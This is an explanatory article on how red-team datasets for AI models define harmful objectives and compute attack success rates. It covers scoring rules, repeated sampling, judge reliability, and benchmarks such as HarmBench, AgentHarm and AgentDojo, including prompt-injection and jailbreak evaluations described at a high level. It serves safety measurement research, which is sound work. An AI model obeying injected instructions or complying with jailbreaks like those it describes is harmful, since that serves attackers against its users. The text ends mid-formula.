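# Choosing the unit of measurement in red-team datasets: one harmful objective per record, or several

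## Red-team records, attack success rates and test items

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With AI models, people or purpose-built programs usually do this by sending requests meant to draw out behaviour that the developer wants to prevent, such as help with a crime. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives almost the same working definition and adds that the field has no consensus on the scope of the practice or on how to assess its results. Testers nevertheless collect their requests in datasets, run them against one model after another, and publish the share that succeed as a safety score. This score is the attack success rate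 (ASR), and a lower rate indicates a safer model.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on what the testers count. Suppose they hold ten conversations with a model and pursue three objectives in each, where an objective is one harmful outcome that the attacker wants. The model complies with two objectives in one conversation and one objective in each of four others, for a total of six out of thirty. It refuses everything in the remaining five conversations. If the testers count objectives, the ASR is 6/30, or 20%. If they count conversations, and treat a conversation as a success for the attacker when any objective in it succeeds, the ASR is 5/10, or 50%. Both figures correctly describe the same results, but a reader who sees only one of them in a table can't tell which unit the testers counted.

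Gaps this large appear in real safety documents. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without the extra safeguards that scan for injected instructions, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%). An older model, which takes over when a safety filter blocks the new one, answered most of these requests. Anthropic prints both success rates side by side, which is good practice.

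The same document has a case where the choice of unit changes which model looks safer. In 14 scenarios where the agent operates a computer through its screen, Fable 5.1 failed in two attempts out of 2,800, each in a different scenario. Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking on, failed in five attempts, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 looks safer if we count failed attempts (0.07% against 0.18%), but Opus 5 looks safer if we count scenarios with a failure (one against two). Anthropic treats the difference between the attempt rates as noise, which is surely right with counts this small. The arithmetic is the same as in the toy example, with attempts and scenarios in place of objectives and conversations.

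### What a record holds

A record is one row of a red-team dataset and the unit that is scored. A complete record contains a request, an attack (the wording or technique meant to get the request past the model's safeguards), the model's response, a verdict on that response, and usually a label for the category of harm. Many datasets supply only the request and the label, and testers add the rest when they run the test.

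Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released one of the early large collections, with 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. A worker first wrote a short description of the plan, then held an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant, keeping to a single topic as instructed. At every turn the worker picked the more harmful of two possible responses. Each record was a whole conversation, and its score was the worker's own rating of the attack at the end, from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, instead counts unique harmful behaviours and treats a rephrased request as part of the attack.

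The *judge*, which issues the verdict, may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or another AI model. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026). They found that 39 used a trained classifier, 35 a language model with written instructions, 14 a search for refusal phrases and 13 human annotators, with many papers combining several. They then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. The judges' ASRs for the two models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while one human annotator's labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. One judge gave Llama 2 a higher ASR than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%), though the difference was not statistically significant after correction. Another gave Llama 3 the higher ASR (7.7% against 3.5%).

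### How testers compute the ASR

Of those 76 papers, 66 report an ASR. The calculation is a division:

ASR = successful units ÷ scored units

All the difficulty sits in the word "units". Wan and colleagues define the ASR as a share of attempts, an attempt being one run of an attack that yields one response or one finished conversation. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that the name misleads. What studies report, they point out, is the share of attack *goals* that the attacker met, where a goal is normally a "base harmful prompt", the plain request before any disguise. A goal in this sense is an objective. The formula that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give for this version amounts to

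ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ maxₜ J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ)

Here n is the number of goals, qᵢ is the i-th goal, and yᵢₜ is the model's response to it on attempt t. J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Because the formula takes the maximum over attempts, a goal counts as a success if any attempt succeeds, and the other attempts don't affect the result.

That makes the number of attempts matter a great deal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a series of 90 attempts about 60% of the time, though no individual attempt has become any more effective. Nguyen and colleagues saw something like this when they put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no attack technique at all. With one response per request, their strictest judge found no successes.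 With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests. (A rough manual check suggested 42%.)

Some published comparisons of jailbreaking methods, which get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, have measured success differently for each method. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 study that reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. The study drew 392 responses to each request with its own method and kept the most promising, but drew only one with the rival. The new method may be better, but one can't conclude that from these two rates.

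### Finding a failure and measuring safety

Not all red teaming needs an attack success rate (ASR). Ganguli and colleagues set out to "discover, measure, and attempt to reduce" harmful outputs, and discovering a harmful output doesn't require measuring how often it occurs. If a tester gets a model to give real help with a serious crime, the developer has something to fix, whether it took one attempt or four hundred and whether or not the same conversation also pursued other objectives. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of result an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of ASRs. A dataset built only for discovery can therefore include any number of objectives in each record.

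Measurement involves claims that go beyond the saved transcripts, such as that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard helped. Chouldechova and colleagues compare it to a drug trial. A trial might find that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Concluding that the new treatment is better extends that finding to patients who were not in the trial. Statisticians call the quantity in the wider world the *estimand*, and the figure from the trial is an estimate of it. For a red-team dataset, the estimand might be the probability that an attacker achieves an objective drawn at random from all those the testers care about, or the probability that a conversation pursuing three such objectives produces at least one harm. These are different quantities, and comparing an estimate of one with an estimate of the other is like comparing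 two-year survival under one drug with three-year survival under another.

The two jobs also call for different methods. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, separates unstructured from structured red teaming. In unstructured red teaming, testers get a broad instruction and use their imagination. In structured red teaming, they follow a written specification that fixes the categories of attack, the minimum number of items in each, the spread of difficulty and the scoring rubric. Unstructured work is good at finding unexpected problems, but a percentage computed from it is hard to interpret because nobody knows how difficult the attacks were or how much of the range of possible attacks they covered.

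The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns against concluding that a model is safe because a red team found no failures, since red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. Finding no failures means an attack success rate of zero. To interpret that rate, readers need to know how many items the team tested and whether each item was one harmful objective or a record containing several.

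### Models as test-takers, records as items

Psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities and traits through tests, exists because important decisions about people came to depend on noisy scores that test-takers could manipulate. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, argue that safety evaluation is now in the same position, and they apply psychometric methods to it. They treat language models as the test-takers, each prompt as an *item* (one scored question), and a safe response as a correct answer. They fitted a psychometric model to responses from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted a similar model to six benchmarks, including *HarmBench* and 1,000 items from the attacks that Ganguli's team collected.

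Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that predict each response from a property of the test-taker and properties of the item. The property of the test-taker is a *latent trait*: nobody observes it directly, and analysts infer it from the pattern of responses. Here it is something like resistance to harmful requests. Both teams use the two-parameter model:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

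P(safe) is the probability that a given model responds safely to a given item. θ (theta) is the model's level on the latent trait, with higher values meaning safer. The item's difficulty, b, is the value of θ at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. An item with a high b is a strong attack that draws unsafe responses even from fairly safe models. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply the probability changes around b, and so how well the item separates safer models from less safe ones.

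For a model with θ = 2 and an item with b = 1 and a = 1.5, a(θ − b) is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.223, and P(safe) is 1/1.223, or about 0.82. A model with θ = 1 has a probability of exactly 0.5 on the same item. If the item discriminated poorly, with a = 0.5, the stronger model's probability would fall to 0.62, and the item would be much less useful for telling which of the two models is safer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether they could give every item the same a, and rejected that simplification on all eight benchmarks.

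From here on, a safe response scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0 in IRT formulas, while the ASR counts the unsafe responses. For example, the model with θ = 2 has an 82% chance of responding safely to the item above, so the attack has an 18% chance of success.

The formula takes one verdict per item. When a record pursues three objectives, an analyst can combine the three verdicts into a single 1 or 0 using a scoring rule, or split the record into three items that share a conversation. Either choice affects the two properties that psychometricians ask of any test.

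*Reliability* is the degree to which a score would repeat if someone ran the test again under the same conditions. Chance lowers it because a model can give different answers to the same request and because any dataset contains only a sample of the possible requests. Reliability is a concern in red teaming because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all affect the outcome.

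*Validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. A score can be perfectly repeatable without being valid. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, so a model that answered helpfully would be scored as unsafe on every rerun. Judge errors can also make scores invalid. In one of their constructed examples, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but it overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, giving measured ASRs of 60% and 46%.

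An ill-chosen unit is the same kind of problem, and collecting more data does not fix it. With ten thousand conversations instead of ten, the 20% and the 50% from the opening example would each become more precise but no closer together. Whoever builds the dataset therefore has to decide whether a record should pursue one harmful objective or several, and if several, what its score measures.

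## What counts as one objective

Testers need a way to count objectives before they can decide whether a record should hold one or several. The same harmful request can count as one objective or many, depending on how finely a tester divides it, and well-known datasets divide requests differently.

### From harm category to single response

The table lists six units that a tester could count, from largest to smallest. The example is a phishing email, which tricks people into giving away their passwords.

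| Unit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | A broad class of harms | Fraud |
| Objective | One harmful outcome that the attacker wants | A phishing email aimed at a bank's customers |
| Prompt wording | One way of asking for that outcome | The request presented as material for staff training |
| Conversation | The exchange in which the attacker asks | Four turns that lead up to the email |
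| Attempt | One run of the attack | The third time the tester runs those four turns |
| Single response | One reply from the model | The reply to the second turn |

The units don't always nest the way the table suggests, because an attacker can pursue two objectives in one conversation or one objective across many. If each attack is a single message, counting conversations, attempts or responses gives the same total.

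*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) keeps most of these units apart. Its dataset has 100 rows, one for each distinct misuse behaviour. Each row has five fields: a name for the behaviour, the request, an opening sentence that a compliant model might give, a harm category, and the source of the request. It stores the attacks in a separate collection, where a sample record lists 30 queries to the target model and one verdict, that the jailbreak succeeded. The record shows how many queries went into that one success, which an attack success rate alone would not.

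The choice of unit doesn't always change the findings. Ganguli and colleagues used an automated model to score every reply in a conversation for harmlessness. To get one score per conversation, they could use either the average score or the worst. The choice made no significant difference to their results, so they used the worst.

### Objectives met and attacks that succeed

Although most ASRs count objectives met, as Chouldechova and colleagues observed, usage isn't uniform. *HarmBench* defines the rate for one behaviour as the share of test cases that bring the behaviour about:

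ASR(y) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ′, y)

Here y is the behaviour, N is the number of test cases (attack prompts meant to elicit y), and xᵢ′ is the model's response to the i-th test case. The classifier c returns 1 if the response exhibits y and 0 if it doesn't. If three of ten test cases work, the formula gives 30%. A tester who checks only whether at least one test case worked would record a full success for the same behaviour.

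Testing several jailbreak templates on several objectives gives at least three possible success rates. Say template A succeeds on objectives 1 to 4 out of ten, and template B on objectives 3 to 7. Nine of the twenty attempts succeed (45%). The better template succeeds on five objectives (50%). An attacker who can use either template achieves seven objectives (70%). Chouldechova and colleagues treat the 50% and the 70% as estimates of different estimands, and they found published papers using the name "Top-1" for both.

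To compute any rate per objective, a tester has to know where one objective stops and the next begins.

### A test for separate objectives

Two harmful outcomes that an attacker might want from the same record are separate objectives if the attacker could achieve one without the other and a judge would record the difference.

The first condition concerns the attack and the second concerns the scoring. If two outcomes always succeed or fail together, the tester can learn only one fact from them. If one can succeed without the other, the tester can learn two, but a judge that returns one verdict for the whole response loses part of that information. Tying a verdict to one objective takes some care. *HarmBench* checked whether classifiers gave credit for responses that carried out an unrelated harmful behaviour. Many classifiers from earlier work did poorly on this and two similar checks.

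The test applies only to outcomes the attacker wants, which matters when a harmful task has several necessary steps. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) contains tasks for AI agents, which act through tools such as web search and email. In one task, the user tells the agent to find a seller of forged passports and email an order. The grading program checks whether the agent used all the expected tools, used them in the right order, wrote to the right address, and ordered the passport in the email. An agent can pass one check and fail another, for example by writing to the right address about something else, and the program records each result. The four checks still belong to one objective, because the attacker wants a passport and gains nothing from correctly ordered tool calls alone.

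A step counts as a separate objective if the attacker would value its result on its own. Stolen login details, for example, are useful even if the planned money transfer fails. By contrast, a sample item in *HarmBench* pairs a photograph of a lock with a request to identify the model and name the tools needed to get past it. Identifying a lock harms nobody, so this is one objective in two parts.

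National-security benchmarks are harder to sort. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) contains 500 adversarial prompts, each with its own rubric of four to seven yes/no questions. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya et al., 2026) extends the benchmark to Korean and maps each rubric question to one of seven dimensions of harm, including acquiring a harmful item, turning it into a weapon, delivering it and choosing a target. Most of these dimensions read as stages of a single plan. But *ROK-FORTRESS* also ranks the questions by severity, and its top tier includes disclosures that Lee and colleagues consider catastrophic in themselves, such as the location of a secret facility. An attacker might want only that disclosure, so a question about it can count as a separate objective.

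Other rubric questions clearly fail this test. The original rubrics also covered harms of omission, such as a missing safety warning, but Lee and colleagues removed these. No attacker tries to obtain a missing warning. The number of questions in a rubric is therefore a poor guide to the number of objectives in the prompt.

Harm categories are a poor guide to the number of objectives too. A request for a threatening message full of ethnic slurs falls under both violence and hate, but the attacker wants one message. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) file each prompt in *AILuminate*, the safety benchmark of the industry association MLCommons, under one of 12 hazard categories. They warn annotators that the response may be unacceptable under a different category, or under several, and tell them to decide only whether it is unacceptable under any. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023),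 crowdworkers instead checked each question-and-answer pair against 14 harm categories and marked it safe only if it fell under none of them.

Neither procedure turns one request into two objectives, because a single harm can fit two descriptions. Ji and colleagues report a correlation of 0.408 between their labels for discrimination and hate speech, so one label often appears without the other. That may only mean that different questions raise different harms. Counting two objectives in the threatening message requires assuming that the attacker would be satisfied with either the threat or the slurs alone.

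The easy case is a message with two unrelated requests, such as one for a phishing email and one for a fake medical certificate. These are two objectives and need separate verdicts, because the model can fulfill one and refuse the other, and either output would help the attacker. If the model refuses only one request, a judge that searches for refusal phrases might mark the whole attack as a failure, and a judge given only the phishing email as the objective would miss the certificate.

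Counting objectives takes more judgement when the attacker's aim changes during a conversation. An attacker who rephrases a refused request is still pursuing the same objective, but one who gives up on getting insults and starts asking for someone's home address has taken up a second. Ganguli and colleagues guarded against this drift by telling workers to keep to a single topic and having them write down their plan beforehand. But workers then rated the whole conversation only on how well they had got the assistant to "say something bad", so someone who planned one harm and stumbled on another could honestly report a success.

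The last case is an agent with two tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an agent a legitimate task, such as summarising a day's appointments, and uses prompt injection to add a second task from an attacker. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it completed the attacker's. Each task can succeed or fail separately, but only the attacker's is harmful, so the record has one harmful objective and two results.

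It is still useful to record whether the agent completed the user's task. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which uses AgentDojo to test a defence, reports an attack success rate (ASR) of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default system prompt. The experimenters found that the agent had often put off financial actions because the instructions left out details, so the zero may partly reflect how little the agent did. They switched to a system prompt that tells the agent to proceed without asking for clarification.

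An attacker might also want to stop the agent from completing the user's task, which adds a second objective. Debenedetti and colleagues allow for this by measuring how often the agent completes the user's task with no adversarial side effects. They sometimes report the remaining share of cases as an *untargeted* attack success rate. If the agent completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's, an attacker who wanted disruption has succeeded, but one who wanted a payment has failed. For most of the 2024 models they tested, the share of user tasks completed fell by 10 to 25 percentage points under attack.

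Even a change of names can create a new objective. Lee and colleagues compare how models respond in English and Korean, and in American and Korean settings. Translating a prompt rewords the same objective, but in other variants they replace American institutions and places with Korean ones, for example one military test site with another, and treat the attacker's intent as unchanged. Under the test above, secrets about two different sites are two objectives, since a model could reveal one and withhold the other. This is not a problem in their study, because they average each set of variants separately and compare the averages. It would be a problem if someone pooled the variants and reported the total as the number of harms tested.

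### How existing datasets draw the line

Most rows in the well-known datasets hold one harmful objective. The datasets differ more in how many verdicts each row receives. The last column of the table shows the result of the test for each format as a whole, and individual rows may differ.

| Dataset | One row | Verdicts on one response or run | Harmful objectives per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic transcripts, Ganguli and colleagues | An open conversation | One rating from 0 to 4 | One by instruction, but workers could drift |
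| BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues | A question and an answer | 14 harm labels, then safe or unsafe | Usually one |
| *HarmBench* | One behaviour | One | One |
| JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues | One behaviour | One | One |
| AgentHarm, Andriushchenko and colleagues | A multi-step agent task | Several checks, with partial credit | One |
| AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues | A user's task and an injected task | Two | One, or two if disruption counts |
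| AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues | One prompt | One | Usually one |
| FORTRESS, Knight and colleagues | One prompt with a rubric | Four to seven | Usually one, sometimes more |

BeaverTails usually has one objective per record because Ji and colleagues took only the opening question from each of a large number of red-team conversations, mainly ones that Ganguli's team had collected. The questions average fewer than 14 words, which leaves little room for a second aim. Dropping the later turns also excludes anything an attacker could only have got by the third or fourth turn. The same source material therefore produced one dataset of conversations and another of single questions, and success rates from the two would measure different things.

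AILuminate files each prompt under one of 12 hazard categories, but a reply can be marked unacceptable for a different hazard. The official test set has 1,000 prompts per category. If a prompt filed under defamation draws a reply that is hateful but defames nobody, the annotator still marks it "unacceptable" and does not record why. The defamation results can therefore include other kinds of failure. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to grade a whole product, but less useful to a developer who wants to know which safeguard to fix.

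*AgentHarm*, by contrast, grades one objective with many checks. Its developers concede that a perfectly successful run may sometimes score less than 100% because some of the criteria are open-ended, so a missed check does not prove that the attacker failed. An agent can also make one or more tool calls before it refuses, so *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the benchmark, applies its refusal judge to every message in a run rather than only the first response.

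Row counts can also overstate the number of objectives, even where no row is an exact duplicate. The 440 tasks in AgentHarm come from 110 base behaviours, each in four versions: detailed or open-ended, with or without a hint. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment, which produces 629 test cases from 27 attacker goals. The larger release of BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled prompt-response pairs, but only 99,734 are distinct because several crowdworkers labelled each pair, and those contain 16,851 distinct prompts. ROK-FORTRESS turns 1,235 tasks into 3,810 prompts by adding variants. All four papers publish the figures needed to work this out, but a reader who took the largest number for the number of harms tested would overstate it by a factor of four for AgentHarm and more than twenty for AgentDojo.

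The responses in the two oldest collections are weak evidence about current systems. Ganguli's crowdworkers attacked models of at most 52 billion parameters in 2022, and the answers in the first BeaverTails release came from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. The requests have stayed in use longer, and Spagliardi's team was still using some of the attacks from Ganguli's Anthropic collection in 2026.

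The agent benchmarks remain in regular use. *StepGuard* (2026), a study of guard models that screen an agent's actions, uses both AgentHarm and AgentDojo. *Render Before Reading* runs its static tests on 130 of AgentDojo's task pairs, so its ASR covers a different set of pairs from an ASR on the full 629 cases. Lee and colleagues took 739 prompt pairs from FORTRESS, which is more than its public release contains but fewer than the full set. Knight and colleagues put the full set at 1,010 prompts, 500 of them public.

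### Double-barrelled questions and single-point items

Survey researchers have long warned against the *double-barrelled question*, which asks about two things but accepts only one answer, such as "Is the bus service cheap and reliable?" A passenger who finds the buses cheap but unreliable has no good answer. Some of these passengers will say yes and others no, so the analyst can't tell them apart from passengers who think the service is both cheap and reliable, or neither.

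People who write educational tests follow a similar rule, that each item should test one point of content. An arithmetic problem wrapped in difficult prose tests reading as well as arithmetic, and a wrong answer doesn't show which skill the pupil lacks. Both rules exist because a score should have one interpretation, and combining two things in an item gives its score at least two.

Some red-team scoring makes the mistake of combining several questions into one, such as when an annotator must say whether a response is unacceptable under *any* of 12 categories. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers re-rate a sample of transcripts on the same broad question about getting the assistant to say something bad, and agreement was weak. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings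 to success or failure. The vagueness of the question may have contributed, but the study wasn't designed to isolate that cause, and people also disagree about how bad a given sentence is.

A survey question that asks about two things has to be split, because respondents must fit two opinions into one answer and one of them is lost. Red-team records differ because a model replies in free text, and a judge can go back to that text and score each objective separately. Ji and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues both had annotators look at a prompt and a response, but Ji's team kept 14 labels and Ghosh's kept a single verdict. Information in a red-team dataset is therefore often lost on the scoring form, and a better form can recover it if someone has saved the responses. This weakens the case for banning multi-objective records outright, since scoring the objectives separately can sometimes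 replace splitting the prompt.

Judging each objective separately doesn't help much when the model refuses everything. If one message asks for both the phishing email and the medical certificate, a model may decline the whole message. The judge can accurately mark both objectives as failed, but the transcript doesn't show whether the model would have refused each request on its own or whether the more blatant one revealed the other as harmful. The tester can only find out by sending the requests separately.

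## How several objectives become one score

When a judge scores each objective in a record separately, the tester gets several verdicts per record but usually wants to publish one number. A scoring rule turns the verdicts into that number. Two testers with identical transcripts and verdicts can report attack success rates (ASRs) of 49% and 1% if they use different rules.

### Three scoring rules

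Suppose a record has k objectives and the attacker achieves each one independently with probability p. The table shows three ways to score the record, the average score under each, and the value of that average when k = 3 and p = 0.2.

| Rule | Score for one record | Average score | p = 0.2, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any succeeded | 1 if the attacker achieves at least one objective, otherwise 0 | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 0.488 |
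| All succeeded | 1 if the attacker achieves every objective, otherwise 0 | p^k | 0.008 |
| Share | Objectives achieved ÷ k | p | 0.2 |

The attacker misses a given objective with probability 1 − p, and so misses all k of them with probability (1 − p)^k. Under "any", the attacker needs to achieve at least one objective, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Under "all", the attacker needs to achieve all k, which has probability p^k. Under "share", each objective adds 1/k to the score with probability p, so it contributes p/k on average, and the k contributions sum to p.

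With p = 0.2 and k = 3, the attacker achieves no objectives in 51.2% of records, one in 38.4%, two in 9.6% and all three in 0.8%. "Any" counts the last three groups as successes, and "all" counts only the last. In the earlier example of ten conversations, the attacker never achieved all three objectives, so the ASR would have been 0% under "all", compared with 50% under "any" and 20% under "share".

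The gap widens as records grow. With five objectives, "any" gives 67%, "all" gives 0.03%, and "share" still gives 20%. Someone who merges single-objective records into larger ones therefore makes every model look less safe under "any", although no model has changed. (Merging also affects how difficult a record is and how much it reveals about a model, which is a separate problem.)

These figures assume that the objectives in a record succeed or fail independently. If they always succeed or fail together, the attacker achieves all three in 20% of records and none in the rest, so every rule gives 0.2. If no two objectives ever succeed in the same record, "any" rises to 0.6 and "all" falls to 0. "Share" stays at 0.2 in every case because an average doesn't depend on how the successes cluster, though its margin of error does.

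Real results often lie between independence and perfect correlation. For example, Vietnam's graduation exam groups true/false statements in fours, and Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, gave it to eight language models. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, misjudged 7.4% of the statements. If its mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every statement, it would have made at least one mistake in 26.5% of the questions. It did so in 19%, so the mistakes clustered, perhaps because some questions were harder than others. If each mistake had been a successful attack, the ASR would have been 7.4% under "share" and 19% under "any".

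### When the rules rank models differently

The rules give different numbers, and they can also rank models differently. For example, two models might be tested on records with two independent objectives. Model A complies with each objective half the time, while Model B nearly always complies with the first and never with the second.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that objective 1 succeeds | 0.5 | 0.9 |
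| Chance that objective 2 succeeds | 0.5 | 0 |
| ASR under "any" | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| ASR under "all" | 0.25 | 0 |
| ASR under "share" | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Model A looks worse under "share" and "all", and model B looks worse under "any". With two objectives, "any" equals p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success probabilities. Subtracting p₁p₂ avoids counting a record twice when both objectives succeed. This happens in a quarter of model A's records, which reduces the sum from 1.0 to 0.75, but never in model B's, so its sum stays at 0.9.

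Over 1,000 records, an attacker would on average get 1,000 harmful outcomes from model A, spread over 750 conversations, and 900 from model B, spread over 900 conversations. Which model is safer depends on whether one cares about the number of harms or the number of conversations that produce any, and neither choice is mistaken.

| Rule | The question it answers | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Any succeeded | How often does a record produce at least one harm? | An attacker who would be satisfied with any of the outcomes, or a company estimating how many conversations it will have to investigate |
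| All succeeded | How often does the attacker get the complete set? | Outcomes that are worth far more together, such as a phishing email and a fake website to match |
| Share | What proportion of the harms that attackers seek do they get? | Estimating the total number of harms, or comparing models across datasets with records of different lengths |

The "all" rule is relevant only when each outcome has some value alone and the combination has much more. Steps that are worthless on their own make up a single objective.

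None of the three takes severity into account. If objective 1 is a rude poem and objective 2 is serious help with a weapon, most people would strongly prefer model B. A weighted share can reflect this. With a weight of 1 on the first objective and 9 on the second, model A scores 0.50 and model B scores 0.09. But the weights are a value judgement, and a tester who chooses them after seeing the results can produce almost any ranking. Publishing both success rates for each model avoids the need to choose weights and also shows the developer of model B what to fix.

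### Records with unequal numbers of objectives

"Share" is still ambiguous when records hold different numbers of objectives. Suppose a dataset has eight records with one objective each and two records with six each. The attacker succeeds in four of the eight small records and achieves one objective in each of the large ones. That makes six successes out of 20 objectives, or 30%. Computing the share for each record and then averaging the ten results gives 43%. This second method counts an objective in a small record six times as much as one in a large record.

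Written out, with M records, N objectives in total, and nⱼ objectives in record j:

Average over objectives = (1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ Xᵢⱼ

Average over records = (1/M) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ Xᵢⱼ

Xᵢⱼ is 1 if the attacker achieves objective i in record j, and 0 otherwise.

Medical statisticians face this problem in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools, rather than individual people, to a treatment. In *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2024) distinguish an average that weights each participant equally from one that weights each group equally. They recommend choosing between the two before choosing a statistical method, because a standard analysis of group averages can give a biased estimate of the participant average. They re-analysed one published trial using four estimands, two that weight participants equally and two that weight groups equally. The odds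 ratio was 1.38 (p = 0.17) for one estimand and 1.83 (p = 0.03) for another, so only the second result would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The two averages agree if success does not depend on record size. If it does, they can still agree on the difference between two models, as long as that difference is the same for small and large records. The averages can differ when cluster size is *informative*, the term Kahan and colleagues use when outcomes or treatment effects vary with the size of the group.

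The number of objectives in a red-team record is probably often related to how likely each one is to succeed. For example, a message with six harmful requests gives a model six chances to detect a problem and refuse all of them. A tester can check for this relationship by tabulating success rates separately for records with one objective, two objectives and so on. If the rates differ, the average over objectives estimates the chance that a randomly chosen objective succeeds, while the average over records describes the typical record. A dataset with one objective per record doesn't require a choice between these averages.

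### Repeated attempts

A tester who makes K attempts at one objective and counts a success if any attempt works is applying the "any" rule to attempts. The formula is the same, with K in place of k, and the effects of multiple objectives and repeated attempts compound. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, a record with three objectives and 30 attempts at each has about a 60% chance of at least one success, the same as the earlier series of 90 attempts at one objective.

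Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and another scored 0.31. The higher-scoring method drew 392 responses, eight at each of 49 settings that control how a model picks its words. The other method spent 500 steps refining a piece of text to add to the request, then drew one response. An objective with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time. The researchers suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the 500 intermediate texts and count a success for the lower-scoring method if any of them worked.

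They also put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat and drew 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes its answers unusually varied. The ASR was 0.83. An earlier study had reported 0.31 for the same requests with one response each, and 0.88 for the best of the 17 jailbreak methods it tested on this model. Most of the other methods scored below 0.6. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so 0.83 and 0.88 aren't strictly comparable, and some of the 160 requests were fairly innocent. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and its scores are no guide to current models. But the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary, and a new jailbreak that gets 50 tries should have to beat the plain request given the same number.

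How much repetition helps depends on how the chances of success are spread across requests. Imagine two models with a one-attempt ASR of 20%. The first always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80, so its ASR is 20% after any number of attempts. The second complies with every request 20% of the time, so its ASR is almost 100% after 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2 chat models. As they made the responses more random, the one-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the most extreme settings, but the best-of-49 ASR rose. Many requests that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally.

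Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a formula. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. For large K,

ASR after K attempts ≈ 1 − C × K^(−α)

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have almost no chance of success, so the ASR climbs slowly. With α = 0.5 and β = 4.5, for instance, the average request succeeds 10% of the time. The ASR is 45% after ten attempts and 80% after 100. If every request had exactly a 10% chance, the figures would be 65% and over 99.99%. The simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^K, applied to an average p, therefore exaggerates the effect of repetition when requests differ.

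Because α differs between attacks, the number of attempts can also reverse their ranking. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using requests from HarmBench. One of them, which makes small random changes to the text of a request, had a lower ASR than the other after one attempt but a higher ASR after fifteen.

Testers can estimate the ASR for a large number of attempts without running them all. The Beta method used 100 attempts per request to predict the ASR after 1,000, with an average error below two percentage points, compared with about twelve for a simpler baseline. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests reporting the distribution of success probabilities across requests, so readers can calculate the ASR for whatever number of attempts they think a real attacker would make.

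### How judge errors add up

So far the judge has been perfect. For a real one, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

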